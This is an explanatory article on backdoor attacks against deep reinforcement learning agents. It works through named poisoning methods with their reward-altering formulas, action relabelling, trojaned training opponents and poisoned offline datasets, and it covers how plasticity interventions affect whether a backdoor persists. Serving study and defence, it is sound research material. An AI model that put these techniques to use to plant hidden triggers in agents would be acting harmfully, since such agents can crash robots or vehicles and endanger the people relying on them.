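# Backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents and how plasticity interventions change their persistence

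## Reinforcement learning agents, backdoors and loss of plasticity

A backdoor in a deep reinforcement learning agent is a hidden rule in the neural network that controls it. The agent behaves normally until a chosen signal appears, then takes an action that an attacker picked beforehand. Engineers train reinforcement learning agents to control robots, drones and cars, where one wrong action can cause a crash. Many engineers now also use training methods that keep the network able to learn, such as resetting neurons or capping the weights. These methods change the same weights that store a backdoor. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the first broad test of how these methods affect backdoors, using 14,664 training runs.

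### How an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. In Lunar Lander, a small simulated game that researchers often use as a test, the agent has to land a spacecraft between two flags. At each time step it receives a *state*, which here is eight numbers that give the craft's position, speed, tilt and spin, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. It then picks one of four *actions*: fire the main engine, fire the left orientation engine, fire the right one, or do nothing. The simulator returns the next state and a *reward*, a number that is high for a soft landing and strongly negative for a crash.

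The *policy* is the neural network that maps states to actions. It gives a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training looks for the weights that maximise the expected *discounted return*,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

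A good action may lead to reward only much later, so most algorithms also learn a *value function* $V(s)$, an estimate of the discounted return that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. They train it largely on its own estimates, a method called *bootstrapping*. The target for $V(s_t)$ is $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, the reward that just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Because the target includes the network's own estimate, it changes whenever the network does.

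Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind most of the 2026 runs, is an *actor-critic* method. The actor is the policy and the critic is a second network that estimates the value function. The agent plays for a while and records what happened. For each recorded action, PPO computes an *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$, which is how much better things went than the critic had predicted, and then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. To stop one lucky batch from wrecking the policy, it tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ of the action's new probability to its old one and maximises

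$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-c, 1+c)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

so that pushing the ratio further than a small margin $c$ from 1 brings no extra gain. After a few passes PPO throws the batch away and collects a new one. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a recorded reward is genuine.

### What a backdoor is

Suppose the lander receives a reading that its left leg is touching the ground while it is still high in the air. A backdoored agent fires its main engine every time this happens because an attacker has trained its network to do so, while a clean agent has no particular reason to. The false reading is the *trigger* and firing the main engine is the *target action*.

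The example combines two backdoors that Ma and colleagues tested. One paired a falsified leg sensor with the right orientation engine, and the other paired a falsified tilt reading with the main engine. Their false leg reading was 0, for "no contact", which is what an unaltered sensor gives throughout the descent. The example uses a false "contact" in mid-air instead because it is clearer.

The attacker has a function $\mathcal{F}_s(s,\delta)$ that writes the trigger $\delta$ into a state $s$, and a function $\mathcal{F}_a(\delta)$ that assigns a target action to each trigger. The backdoored policy $\pi_{\theta^\dagger}$ should output $\mathcal{F}_a(\delta)$ on every triggered state and behave like a clean policy on all other states. The second requirement makes the attack hard to notice, and *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as a small statistical distance between the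 two policies' action probabilities.

The same paper separates *action-level* backdoors, where each trigger forces one action, from *policy-level* ones, where a trigger switches the agent to a different behaviour. A driving agent with an action-level backdoor might swerve when it sees the trigger, while one with a policy-level backdoor might head for the hospital instead of the school. The 2026 experiment covers only action-level backdoors, but these can still do severe damage because an attacker can keep the trigger on. When Ma and colleagues did that in Lunar Lander with the main engine as target, the average score fell from 244.13 to −882.97, far below the −175.10 scored by a random policy.

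Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with *adversarial examples*, which also alter what the agent observes. An attacker using an adversarial example doesn't interfere with training, but searches for a small disturbance that happens to fool a finished policy, exploiting a weakness that was already there. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness during training and knows the trigger before anyone deploys the agent.

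*Poisoning* means tampering with the experience or rewards that an agent learns from. It is the usual way to plant a backdoor, but attackers can also use it just to make an agent perform badly. A lander poisoned to perform badly crashes on ordinary flights, and its owner sees this in the score, whereas a backdoored lander scores well on those flights.

### Two scores that mean little apart

Researchers therefore measure two things. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of trigger appearances at which the agent takes the target action:

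$$\text{ASR}=\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of trigger appearances, and $m_i$ is 1 if the agent's action $a_i$ at the $i$-th appearance matches the target action $a_i^\dagger$, and 0 otherwise. Continuous actions, such as a robot's joint torques, almost never match the target exactly, so they count as a match if $\lVert a_i-a_i^\dagger\rVert \le \epsilon$. Ma and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.1 for Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, and to 0.05 everywhere else.

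*Benign task performance* (BTP) is the agent's ordinary score without the trigger, rescaled so that tasks become comparable:

$$\text{BTP}=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\bar{R}-B_l}{B_u-B_l},\,0,\,1\right).$$

$\bar{R}$ is the average return per episode, $B_l$ is the return of a random policy, and $B_u$ is the target score for the task. If random play earns −175 and the target is 200, a lander that averages 106 gets about 0.75.

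An attack can have a high ASR or a high BTP and still be useless. Ma and colleagues report an example of each among the backdoors they planted in finished agents without any plasticity intervention. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, an attack called TrojDRL reached an ASR of 0.785 but left the robot with a BTP of 0.023, too low for anyone to deploy it. In Reacher, a robot arm, an attack called BadRL reached an ASR of only 0.002, and the arm kept a perfect BTP of 1.000 because it had no working backdoor.

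*UNIDOOR* also scores attacks by the harmonic mean of BTP and ASR, $2\cdot\text{BTP}\cdot\text{ASR}/(\text{BTP}+\text{ASR})$, which is high only when both are. This score is about 0.04 for the Hopper case and 0.004 for the Reacher case. A plain average would have given misleadingly high scores of 0.40 and 0.50.

The ASR formula does not correct for chance. An agent that chose actions at random would pick the attacker's target action on a quarter of trigger appearances in Lunar Lander, which has four actions, and on half of them in CartPole, a pole-balancing task with two. An ASR of 0.5 is therefore much stronger evidence of a successful attack on a robot arm with continuous torques than on a CartPole agent.

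### Why a network stops being able to learn

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to learn something new, and *plasticity loss* is its decline as training goes on. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define the loss by comparison with a beginner. Take a network that has already been through a series of tasks and train it on one more. Train a freshly initialised network of the same design on that task too, with the same optimiser. The plasticity loss is the difference between the errors that remain:

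$$C = c\left(\text{trained from old weights}\right)-c\left(\text{trained from fresh weights}\right).$$

If $C$ is positive, the veteran learns worse than the novice.

Plasticity can also be measured without a newly initialized network for comparison. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) adds random offsets to a network's current outputs, trains the network for a fixed number of steps to match the altered outputs, and records the fraction of the initial error that training removes. A fully plastic network removes nearly all of it.

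Reinforcement learning agents tend to lose plasticity even when the task never changes. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026), in *AltNet*, give two reasons. First, the agent produces its own data, so its inputs shift whenever the policy improves. An untrained lander's data comes mostly from tumbles and crashes, while a good one's comes from slow descents. Second, the critic is trained by bootstrapping, which means its targets include its own estimates and drift as those estimates change. In effect, the network has to learn a series of slightly different problems, starting each with the weights it learned on the previous one.

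How fast the task changes also seems to matter. Most experiments on plasticity loss switch tasks abruptly, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss is less of a problem when the change is gradual.

### Three symptoms

Ma and colleagues track three signs that usually accompany plasticity loss.

The first is large weights, measured by the root mean square of all the weights in the network's linear layers, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum W_{ij}^2}$. As the weights grow, an update of the same size changes them proportionally less. *SingularClip* (2026) expresses this as an effective learning rate, the nominal rate divided by the overall size of the weights.

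The second is a low *effective rank*, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a layer really uses. Take the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the layer's weight matrix (the factors by which it stretches its inputs along different directions), divide each by their sum to get $p_k$, and compute

$$\text{erank}(W)=\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right).$$

A layer of 64 neurons with 64 equal singular values has an effective rank of 64. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, the effective rank is close to 1, and the layer responds in much the same way to quite different states. Definitions vary, so values from different papers are not directly comparable. The survey by Klein and colleagues, for example, uses the layer's output features rather than its weights, and counts the singular values needed to reach a fixed share of their total.

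The third is *sharpness*, meaning how steeply the loss rises around the current weights. Ma and colleagues measure it as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which they estimate by power iteration. They start with a random direction, multiply it by the Hessian, rescale, and repeat until it settles on the direction of strongest curvature. This finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute size, which may be negative. The estimates ranged from about −1.7 to 2.7 in one Hopper task and from about −25,800 to 36,400 in one with Half Cheetah, a running robot, so a raw sharpness value from a single task provides very little information.

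Many papers also count *dormant neurons*, units whose activation stays close to zero whatever the input. Klein and colleagues would drop this count and the rank from a standard set of measurements because they suspect that both are by-products of problems with weights and gradients. They would keep weight size and sharpness, and add gradient size.

### The interventions, and how common they are

A *plasticity intervention* is any method built into training to prevent or undo loss of plasticity. Klein and colleagues sort about fifty of them into twelve categories. Ma and colleagues use four families and pick seven methods to represent them.

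| Family | What it acts on | Methods in the 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbing weights | The weights themselves, by clipping or disturbing them | Shrink and Perturb, weight clipping |
| Regularising weights | How the weights develop, through softer constraints | Spectral normalisation, weight decay |
| Controlling activations | The signals that pass between layers | Layer normalisation, ReDo |
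| Controlling the optimiser | How training computes each update | Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) |

The boundaries between the categories are a matter of judgment. For example, ReDo uses activations to find dormant neurons but then resets their weights, and the survey classifies it as a reset method.

These methods are close to standard in research. Of six well-known training recipes that combine several interventions, Klein and colleagues count four that use layer normalisation and three that fully reset some layers. One of the six, BRO, combines resets, layer normalisation and weight decay, and was the best method for simulated robot control when it appeared. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes dense networks as relying on resets to recover their plasticity, but finds that large networks with most of their connections removed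 do not need them. Papers from 2026 add further variants, such as AltNet, which trains two networks in turn so that a freshly reset one never has to act.

Ma and colleagues call plasticity interventions "indispensable built-in components of modern DRL agents", but they don't say how many deployed products or robots use them.

### An unsettled cause

The precise cause of plasticity loss "remains unknown", according to Maheshwari and colleagues. They cite earlier work by Lyle and colleagues, who could construct a counterexample for every proposed indicator where its link with plasticity disappears or reverses. *SingularClip* lists several seemingly unrelated causes, including dormant neurons and an optimiser that still keeps averages from outdated data.

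A sharp loss cannot fully explain loss of plasticity, because flattening the loss is not always the best cure. Klein and colleagues recount an experiment on Atari games in which SAM flattened the loss very effectively, yet resets earned more reward while leaving the loss much sharper. Researchers also disagree about whether the changing data or the changing targets cause more harm. Neurons go dormant even in agents that learn from a fixed dataset, which suggests that the targets do. But some researchers argue that a change of targets alone should require new weights only in the last layer.

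Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, give a mathematical account of plasticity loss with two mechanisms. The first is a loss of rank in the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how an update on one input changes the output on others. The second is that the newest episode's contribution to the gradient shrinks in proportion to its share of the stored experience, which is only $1/k$ after $k$ episodes. Their proof covers algorithms that keep all their old experience. The PPO agents in the backdoor experiment discard theirs after each round, so the second mechanism probably does not apply to them.

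Some apparent plasticity loss may also have a different cause. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained agents on three control tasks with noisy sensors and motors, and in the hardest settings the main failure was diverging value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. Resets combined with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of sensor noise. If researchers cannot yet predict how two interventions together affect ordinary learning, theory alone is unlikely to show how they affect a backdoor.

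### Establishment and persistence

A reasonable first guess is that a network that has lost plasticity is harder to backdoor, because a backdoor is one more thing it has to learn. The results in *UNIDOOR* are consistent with this. On the same six tasks, the average attack success rate was about 0.87 when Ma and colleagues poisoned agents during initial training and 0.75 when they poisoned agents that were already trained. They attribute the drop to reduced plasticity and suggest that more plastic policies may be easier to attack. If so, every plasticity intervention would help the attacker.

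But the guess concerns only how well the backdoor goes in. *Establishment* is how well a backdoor takes hold while poisoned training is still running. *Persistence* is how well an established backdoor survives further training on clean experience. An invented pair of readings for the lander shows the difference:

- When poisoning stops, the false leg reading sets off the main engine 95% of the time: the backdoor is established.
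- After a long stretch of clean training, the same reading sets it off 5% of the time: the backdoor did not persist.

We can't predict the second reading from a high ASR at the end of poisoning, and the two could even move in opposite directions. A very plastic network might learn the backdoor quickly and then overwrite it just as quickly, while a less plastic one might be harder to poison but also harder for its owner to clean.

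## Planting a backdoor by altering the agent's recorded experience

An agent learns from a record of *transitions*, each of which holds a state, an action and the reward that followed. An attacker who can edit a few transitions can plant a backdoor while the agent learns its normal task, by adding the trigger to a stored state and changing the reward so that the target action appears to have produced a high reward.

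The four attacks in the 2026 experiment, TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR, all plant a backdoor by altering the agent's recorded experience. They differ mainly in how the attacker sets the false reward.

### A fixed reward for obeying the trigger

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to plant backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents by poisoning. It considers two attackers. The strong attacker runs a training service the victim has hired, and can alter states, actions and rewards. The weak attacker has tampered with the training environment, and can alter only the states and rewards that reach the agent. Neither can change the network's design or the learning algorithm.

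The agents played Atari video games from screen images, and the trigger was a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner. At regular intervals during training, the attacker added the patch to the image and replaced the reward with

$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } a_t=a^\dagger\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a^\dagger$ is the target action.

The −1 reward for other actions matters as much as the +1 for the target action. If every action earned +1 whenever the patch appeared, the critic would learn to predict +1 there, and no action would have an advantage over the others. The strong attacker ensured that both rewards occurred by forcing the target action in half of the poisoned states and another action in the rest, while the weak attacker had to wait for the agent to try the target action itself.

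Kiourti and colleagues needed to alter only 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) to make the agents take the target action on 99–100% of trigger appearances. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, they turned the trigger patch on at a random moment, left it on, and counted the states until the agent lost a life. Agents poisoned by the strong attacker lasted 24 states on average and those poisoned by the weak attacker 26, so the strong attacker's power to alter actions made little difference in this game. A clean agent lasted 723. Hits of the ball are about 20 states apart, which means the backdoored agents missed almost at once. Without the patch, they survived about as long as the clean agent.

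TrojDRL has two weaknesses. It poisons at regular intervals, regardless of how much the agent's action matters at the time, and it uses the same altered reward in every state.

### Poisoning only the moments that matter

A wrong move in Breakout costs nothing while the ball is travelling away from the paddle, but it costs a life when the ball is about to land. In *BadRL* (2024), Cui, Han and colleagues measured this difference with an *attack value*:

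$$V_A(s)=Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,a^\dagger).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays optimally from then on, and $\pi^*(s)$ is the best action in that state. The attack value is the expected reward the agent loses by taking the target action once. The attacker poisons a state only if its attack value is among the highest seen so far. The reward rule has the same form as TrojDRL's, but it replaces 1 with the game's smallest positive reward to disturb the rewards as little as possible.

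Cui and colleagues also replaced the hand-drawn patch with a computed pattern. They chose the pattern so that the gradient on triggered states (the direction in which training moves the weights) shares as much information as possible with the gradient on clean states. Ordinary training should then strengthen the backdoor instead of overwriting it, so they expect these triggers to be harder to forget when the agent trains on clean data. But they measured the attack's success only during the poisoned training run, not after later clean training.

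With 0.002–0.003% of training steps poisoned, BadRL reached a 100% attack success rate in all four Atari games tested. At the same poisoning rates, TrojDRL reached 99% in Pong but only 35% in Q\*bert, 27% in Breakout and 16% in Space Invaders. BadRL also did more damage with fewer triggers after training. In Breakout, BadRL's triggers appeared in 0.47% of states and cut the agent's score by 85%, while TrojDRL's appeared in 1.04% and cut it by 3%.

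This attack requires much greater access. To estimate $Q^*$, the attacker needs a simulator of the victim's task and unlimited practice in it, which an outsider is unlikely to have if the task is a company's own. Cui and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker does not know the victim's algorithm, but tuning the trigger requires gradients from the victim's network.

BadRL's two choices also conflict. The attacker selects the states where the target action most reduces the agent's return, then gives the smallest available reward for taking it. This worked in four Atari games, but such a reward gives the agent little incentive to take an action that greatly reduces its return.

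### Why a fixed reward cannot work everywhere

Suppose that the trigger appears while the lander is descending. The best action would bring a discounted future return of 10 and the target action only 2, so the target action costs the agent 8 points. A bonus of 1 doesn't come close to covering that, even with a penalty of 1 for refusing:

| Action when the trigger appears | Future return | Total with a fixed reward of ±1 | Total when the reward offsets the future |
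|---|---|---|---|
| Target action | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | (1 − 2) + 2 = 1 |
| Best action | 10 | −1 + 10 = 9 | (0 − 10) + 10 = 0 |

With the fixed reward, refusing is worth 9 and obeying 3, so an agent that learns well will ignore the trigger. The last column shows the remedy that Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proposed in *SleeperNets*. The attacker subtracts from each reward the future return that follows the action. The agent then gets −1 for obeying and −10 for refusing, and with the future return added, obeying is worth exactly 1 more than refusing.

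The attacker could also raise the fixed reward. Any value above ±4 would work in this state, but a state where the target action loses 80 points would need more than ±40. Rathbun and colleagues use two small counterexamples to prove that no fixed reward $\pm c$ works in every environment.

In one of them, refusing the target action keeps the agent alive. The agent loses $c$ now, but it can collect $c$ each time it sees the trigger again and obeys. If the discount factor is high enough, refusing once is worth more than obeying. A larger $c$ doesn't change this because it scales the immediate loss and the later gains equally.

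In the other, the agent can take a short or a long route to a goal. Every step brings another chance of a trigger and its bonus, so the agent learns to take the long route even when no trigger is present, and its ordinary performance suffers. This happens when the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of steps the attacker poisons. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 0.995, so this problem may be rare in practice. The problem in the table doesn't depend on the poisoning rate.

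### Offsetting what the agent stands to lose

The SleeperNets rule for a triggered step is

$$\tilde r_t=\mathbb{1}[a_t=a^\dagger]-\gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. When the agent adds the discounted value of the next state, that value cancels:

$$\tilde r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})=\mathbb{1}[a_t=a^\dagger].$$

Whatever happens afterwards, obeying is worth 1 and refusing 0. Left alone, this would also distort the step before, because the agent would see itself heading into a state with an artificial value. So the attacker corrects the previous reward too:

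$$\tilde r_{t-1}=r_{t-1}-\gamma V(\tilde s_t)+\gamma V(s_t),$$

where $\tilde s_t$ is the state with the trigger and $s_t$ the same state without it. The agent then has no reason to seek or avoid triggered states.

The attacker doesn't know $V$, but can estimate it by waiting for an episode to end and adding up the discounted rewards that followed. The attackers in TrojDRL and BadRL have to decide at each step, before they know how the episode turns out. SleeperNets needs no simulator and alters only states and rewards, but the attacker must control the victim's training process. Rathbun and colleagues argue that this is realistic because server breaches are common, and cite a 2024 industry report that counted 5,175 of them. They give no figure for attacks on machines that train reinforcement learning agents.

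Two theorems back the method. If training finds an optimal policy for the poisoned task, that policy takes the target action with probability 1 in every triggered state. In all other states, it is also optimal for the original task. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Triggered states never occur naturally. In a simulated car task, for example, the trigger made the sensors report four vases around the car when the environment contained only one.
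- Each triggered state corresponds to exactly one clean state.
- The attacker knows the true value of every state and can make rewards as large as needed.

The theorems explain why the attack should work but don't guarantee that it will, because real training rarely reaches an exact optimum and the attacker has only estimates. They also cover only how the backdoor is planted, not whether it persists. Once poisoning stops, the agent returns to the original task, where triggered states never occur and any response to the trigger is equally optimal.

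SleeperNets reached an average attack success rate of 100% on each of six tasks, which included driving, stock trading and Atari games, and the backdoored agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return. TrojDRL's average success rate ranged from 57% to almost 100% across the tasks, and BadRL's from 0.2% to 99%. But Rathbun and colleagues had weakened the other two attacks to match what their own attacker could do, so neither could force the agent's actions, and BadRL had to use a hand-made trigger.

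The tests without the offset are better evidence for the idea itself. In Car Racing, where one wrong turn can spin the car, the same attack succeeded 22% of the time without the offset and 100% with it. TrojDRL, which uses a fixed reward, succeeded 73% of the time but left the agent with about a quarter of its normal return.

SleeperNets also gives weak evidence that a backdoor can survive long stretches without poisoning. The attacker poisoned only while the attack's measured success rate was below 100%, and in Breakout altered about 0.001% of steps, far below the 0.03% allowed. However, the attacker could resume poisoning whenever the success rate fell, so the experiment did not test whether the backdoor would last without further poisoning.

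### The backdoor as a second task

An attack also has to leave the agent good at its ordinary task, and the reward size that achieves this varies between tasks. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues tried a range of fixed rewards on 38 backdoors in six simple control tasks, and no single reward worked for all of them. Larger rewards generally made the backdoor stronger and the agent worse at its ordinary task. Ma and colleagues also object that SleeperNets still requires expert knowledge to fit it to each task.

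They therefore treat the backdoor and the ordinary task as two tasks that share one network. The backdoor is usually much the easier of the two, because it links one signal to one action, so it can crowd out the ordinary task early in training. The attacker waits until the agent has made some progress before poisoning anything, and then uses the rule

$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases}+r^\dagger_t & \text{if } a_t=a^\dagger\\ -r^\dagger_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

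This is TrojDRL's rule with the 1 replaced by an amount $r^\dagger_t$ that changes during training. The attacker tracks the agent's benign task performance and the attack success rate, raising $r^\dagger_t$ if the backdoor lags behind and lowering it if benign performance suffers. The attacker must be able to alter the agent's observations and to read and edit its stored transitions, but does not need to control the algorithm, the network or the training schedule.

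An agent that controls a robot through continuous torques will almost never hit the target action by exploring at random, so the attacker has nothing to reward. The attacker therefore writes the target action into some of the stored transitions. On three simulated robots, the full attack had an average success rate of 0.888. The average fell to 0.421 when Ma and colleagues did not alter the recorded actions, and to 0.011 when they stopped adapting the reward.

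Ma and colleagues compared UNIDOOR with four other reward rules in 13 settings, covering 11 tasks, two of which were run with two algorithms each. UNIDOOR's average success rate was 0.850, against 0.576 for TrojDRL's rule and 0.298 for BadRL's. A rule that added 10 to the reward for every match reached 0.736, but it cut average benign task performance to 0.754, while UNIDOOR kept it at 0.939.

These figures compare only reward rules, because Ma and colleagues took just that part of each rival attack. "BadRL" here therefore lacks the original attack's method of choosing states and its tuned trigger. The comparison did not include SleeperNets.

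Most of the gap between UNIDOOR and TrojDRL comes from the four multi-agent settings, where TrojDRL's rule almost always failed. On the nine single-agent tasks, which the 2026 experiment uses, the averages are much closer, at about 0.89 for UNIDOOR and 0.80 for TrojDRL. UNIDOOR also has better ordinary performance on those tasks, at about 0.94 against 0.87. Planting several backdoors at once is harder, and UNIDOOR's average over the 13 settings dropped to 0.677.

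UNIDOOR was less successful on average against already trained agents, which Ma and colleagues attribute to lost plasticity, but the results varied widely between tasks. With single backdoors, success fell in three of the six tasks but rose slightly in the other three. Much of the average drop comes from Bipedal Walker, where success fell from 0.891 to 0.333. The combined score there was also 0.333, which suggests that the attack worked perfectly in about a third of the runs and not at all in the rest. A general loss of plasticity could contribute to the drop, but it doesn't explain why some tasks became easier to attack.

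UNIDOOR adapts the reward but leaves the trigger as a simple preset value. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimise the trigger instead, choosing when to start poisoning, which part of the state to alter and what value to put there. They find the part of the state that most influences the agent's choices using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. They report success rates of up to 0.9994 in Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, and 0.9796 in Bipedal Walker, with little harm to ordinary performance. An attack can therefore fail because of a badly chosen trigger even when the reward is right, so a low success rate doesn't show that an agent is safe.

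### Rewards outside the natural range

An attacker needs a large reward to offset a large loss, and large rewards are easy to notice. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato raise this objection to earlier attacks, including SleeperNets, in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024, which appeared at a conference in 2025). Every environment has a natural range of rewards, which was 0 to 1 in their Q\*bert experiments. TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A defender could catch these by flagging anything outside the range, with no false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which can remove the attacker's signal even if no one is looking for it.

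The objection is weaker against some versions of these attacks. Kiourti and colleagues chose a penalty of −1 and a bonus of +1 because they assumed rewards between −1 and 1. The penalty stands out only in tasks that never give a negative reward, and the bonus only in tasks where the maximum reward is below 1.

If the attacker keeps rewards within the range, the target action can again lose the agent more future reward than the attacker can make up. Rathbun and colleagues give an example where the target action ends the episode, while the alternative earns a reward of 1 on every later step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the alternative is worth 99, but the attacker can give a reward of at most 1 for the target action. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training doesn't help either, because it changes how often the agent tries the action but not the return that follows.

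Their solution is to falsify the record of which action the agent took. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps where the agent did something that worked out well, adds the trigger to the stored state, and replaces the stored action with the target action. The agent then credits the target action with the success of a different one. The reward rule needs only values that the agent has already seen:

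$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases}U & \text{if the recorded action is } a^\dagger\\ L & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $U$ and $L$ are the highest and lowest rewards so far. In the lander example, take a range of 0 to 1. The best action leads to a future return of 10, and the attacker records it as the target action with a reward of 1. The target action now seems to be worth 11 and any other action at most 10, although no reward has left the range.

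Rathbun and colleagues prove that this idea, which they call *adversarial inception*, gives the same two guarantees as SleeperNets without breaking the limits on reward. The proof assumes that the attacker always knows which action was best. Their practical version, Q-Incept, trains a separate network to estimate this.

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attacks on seven tasks with all rewards kept within the range. At the higher of two poisoning rates, Q-Incept succeeded 100% of the time on five tasks, 93% in a network defence task and 62% in Highway Merge, a driving task. SleeperNets had reached 100% in Highway Merge with unlimited rewards and a poisoning budget of 0.5% of steps. With limited rewards, its success rate was 1.5%, even though the attacker could poison 10% of steps. When they switched off Q-Incept's relabelling of actions in the network defence task, its success rate fell below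 5%.

Even with rewards clipped, the older attacks still worked in Breakout, where SleeperNets reached 100% and TrojDRL 99%, probably because a single wrong action there usually does little harm. In Frogger, where one step at the wrong moment can kill the player, SleeperNets scored 0% and TrojDRL 4%, while Q-Incept reached 100% at the same setting. Clipping rewards therefore protects an agent best where the target action hurts its performance most, but only against attackers who leave the recorded actions unchanged.

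It also protects only agents whose owners control the training. In half of the 2026 experiment, Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads a finished agent, plants the backdoor through further training and then republishes the agent. This attacker doesn't need to break into anyone's server. They can also use rewards of any size, because the next user receives only the altered weights and nobody else sees the rewards.

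## Planting a backdoor through opponents, datasets, simulators or edited weights

Engineers rarely build every part of a reinforcement learning agent themselves. They download training opponents, datasets of recorded experience, simulators, code libraries and sometimes a finished policy. An attacker who supplies one of these can plant a backdoor without breaking into the training machine, and often without altering any rewards.

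### An opponent's moves as the trigger

In a competitive game, each player observes what the other does, so an opponent can deliver a trigger by moving in a certain way. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, were the first to use such a trigger against game-playing agents. They compare the attacker to a driver who can change what a self-driving car's camera records by driving in front of it, but cannot make a landmark disappear.

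The agents controlled simulated bodies in four contests, including sumo wrestling and a race to opposite finish lines. The opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still for a short time. The victim then tried to lose as fast as possible, which makes this a policy-level backdoor.

To build the backdoored agent, the attacker first trains a separate agent to lose quickly. They then record games in which a simple program switches from a winning agent to the losing one when the trigger appears, and train a single network to imitate the recordings. A user could spot the switch in the program's code, but not in the network's weights. The network is an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next, because it has to keep losing after the trigger ends.

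The trigger cut the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Without it, the victim won about as often as a clean agent in three of the four contests, but in sumo it won only 28.1% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the clean agent. In the race between humanoids, the opponent also won less often because most games ended in a tie. The victim's wins fell from 47.1% to 9.9%, and its losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%.

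BACKDOORL makes a backdoor easier to activate, but the attacker still has to train the victim's whole policy and hand it over. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a supply-chain backdoor attack, SCAB. The attacker supplies only an opponent for the victim to train against, and the victim's owner chooses the algorithm and network.

The supplied opponent usually plays to win. Occasionally it gives the trigger, which is doing nothing for four steps, and then infers the victim's response from the game. If the victim responds with the target actions, the opponent plays badly for a while and lets it score. The victim learns that this response raises its score, which is true against this opponent. Every reward is genuine, so an owner who checks for falsified rewards will find none.

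Liu and colleagues tested 12 combinations of game, algorithm and network, with a 3% chance of starting the trigger during training. The share of triggers that set off the full target sequence ranged from 31% in Pong to 91% in Boxing. Networks with an LSTM were more vulnerable in every case, which the researchers attribute to their ability to handle delayed rewards better. Chance explains very little of the attack's success, since in Surround, a game where players try to trap each other, a backdoored agent produced the target sequence only 0.7% of the time against a normal opponent.

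The damage depends on how often the opponent uses the trigger. The most vulnerable Boxing agent scored 82.6 without it, 75.1 when trigger moves took up 5% of the game, and 13.1 when they took up 30%. The attack can also weaken ordinary play. One backdoored Pong agent scored 15.3 against a normal opponent, compared with 18.9 for the same kind of agent after clean training.

SCAB also has a practical weakness. The supplied opponent needs extra code to track its score and switch between behaviours, so the attacker can't distribute it as a plain file of network weights. A user who reads the code might notice the switching.

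### Poisoned records in a shared dataset

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and never acts in the environment during training. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who can publish or alter such a dataset. This attacker needs no access to the environment or the training process, and doesn't know which algorithm the victim will use.

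Most datasets record fairly competent behaviour, so they contain few examples of very harmful actions. The attacker therefore trains an agent on the same data to earn the lowest possible return, and notes which action it takes in each state. They then replace some of the original records with false ones that combine the trigger, the harmful action and a high reward. The attacker writes these false rewards before the victim's training begins and keeps them well within the dataset's normal range.

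For three simulated robots, the trigger was three velocity readings, each set to its median value in the data. For a simulated car, it was a white patch covering less than 1% of the camera image.

Gong and colleagues poisoned 10% of each dataset and trained agents with nine algorithms. Without the trigger, performance fell by 3.4% on average. A trigger lasting 20 steps cut performance by 47% for the car and by 54–65% for the robots. For the robots, 20 consecutive triggered steps reduced performance more than 20 spread across the episode, probably because a robot can recover more easily from one bad action than from several in a row.

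One of the nine algorithms, behavioural cloning, copies the recorded actions and ignores rewards. Its return in the Hopper task still fell by 86%. The false actions alone planted the backdoor, so removing suspicious rewards would not have protected that agent.

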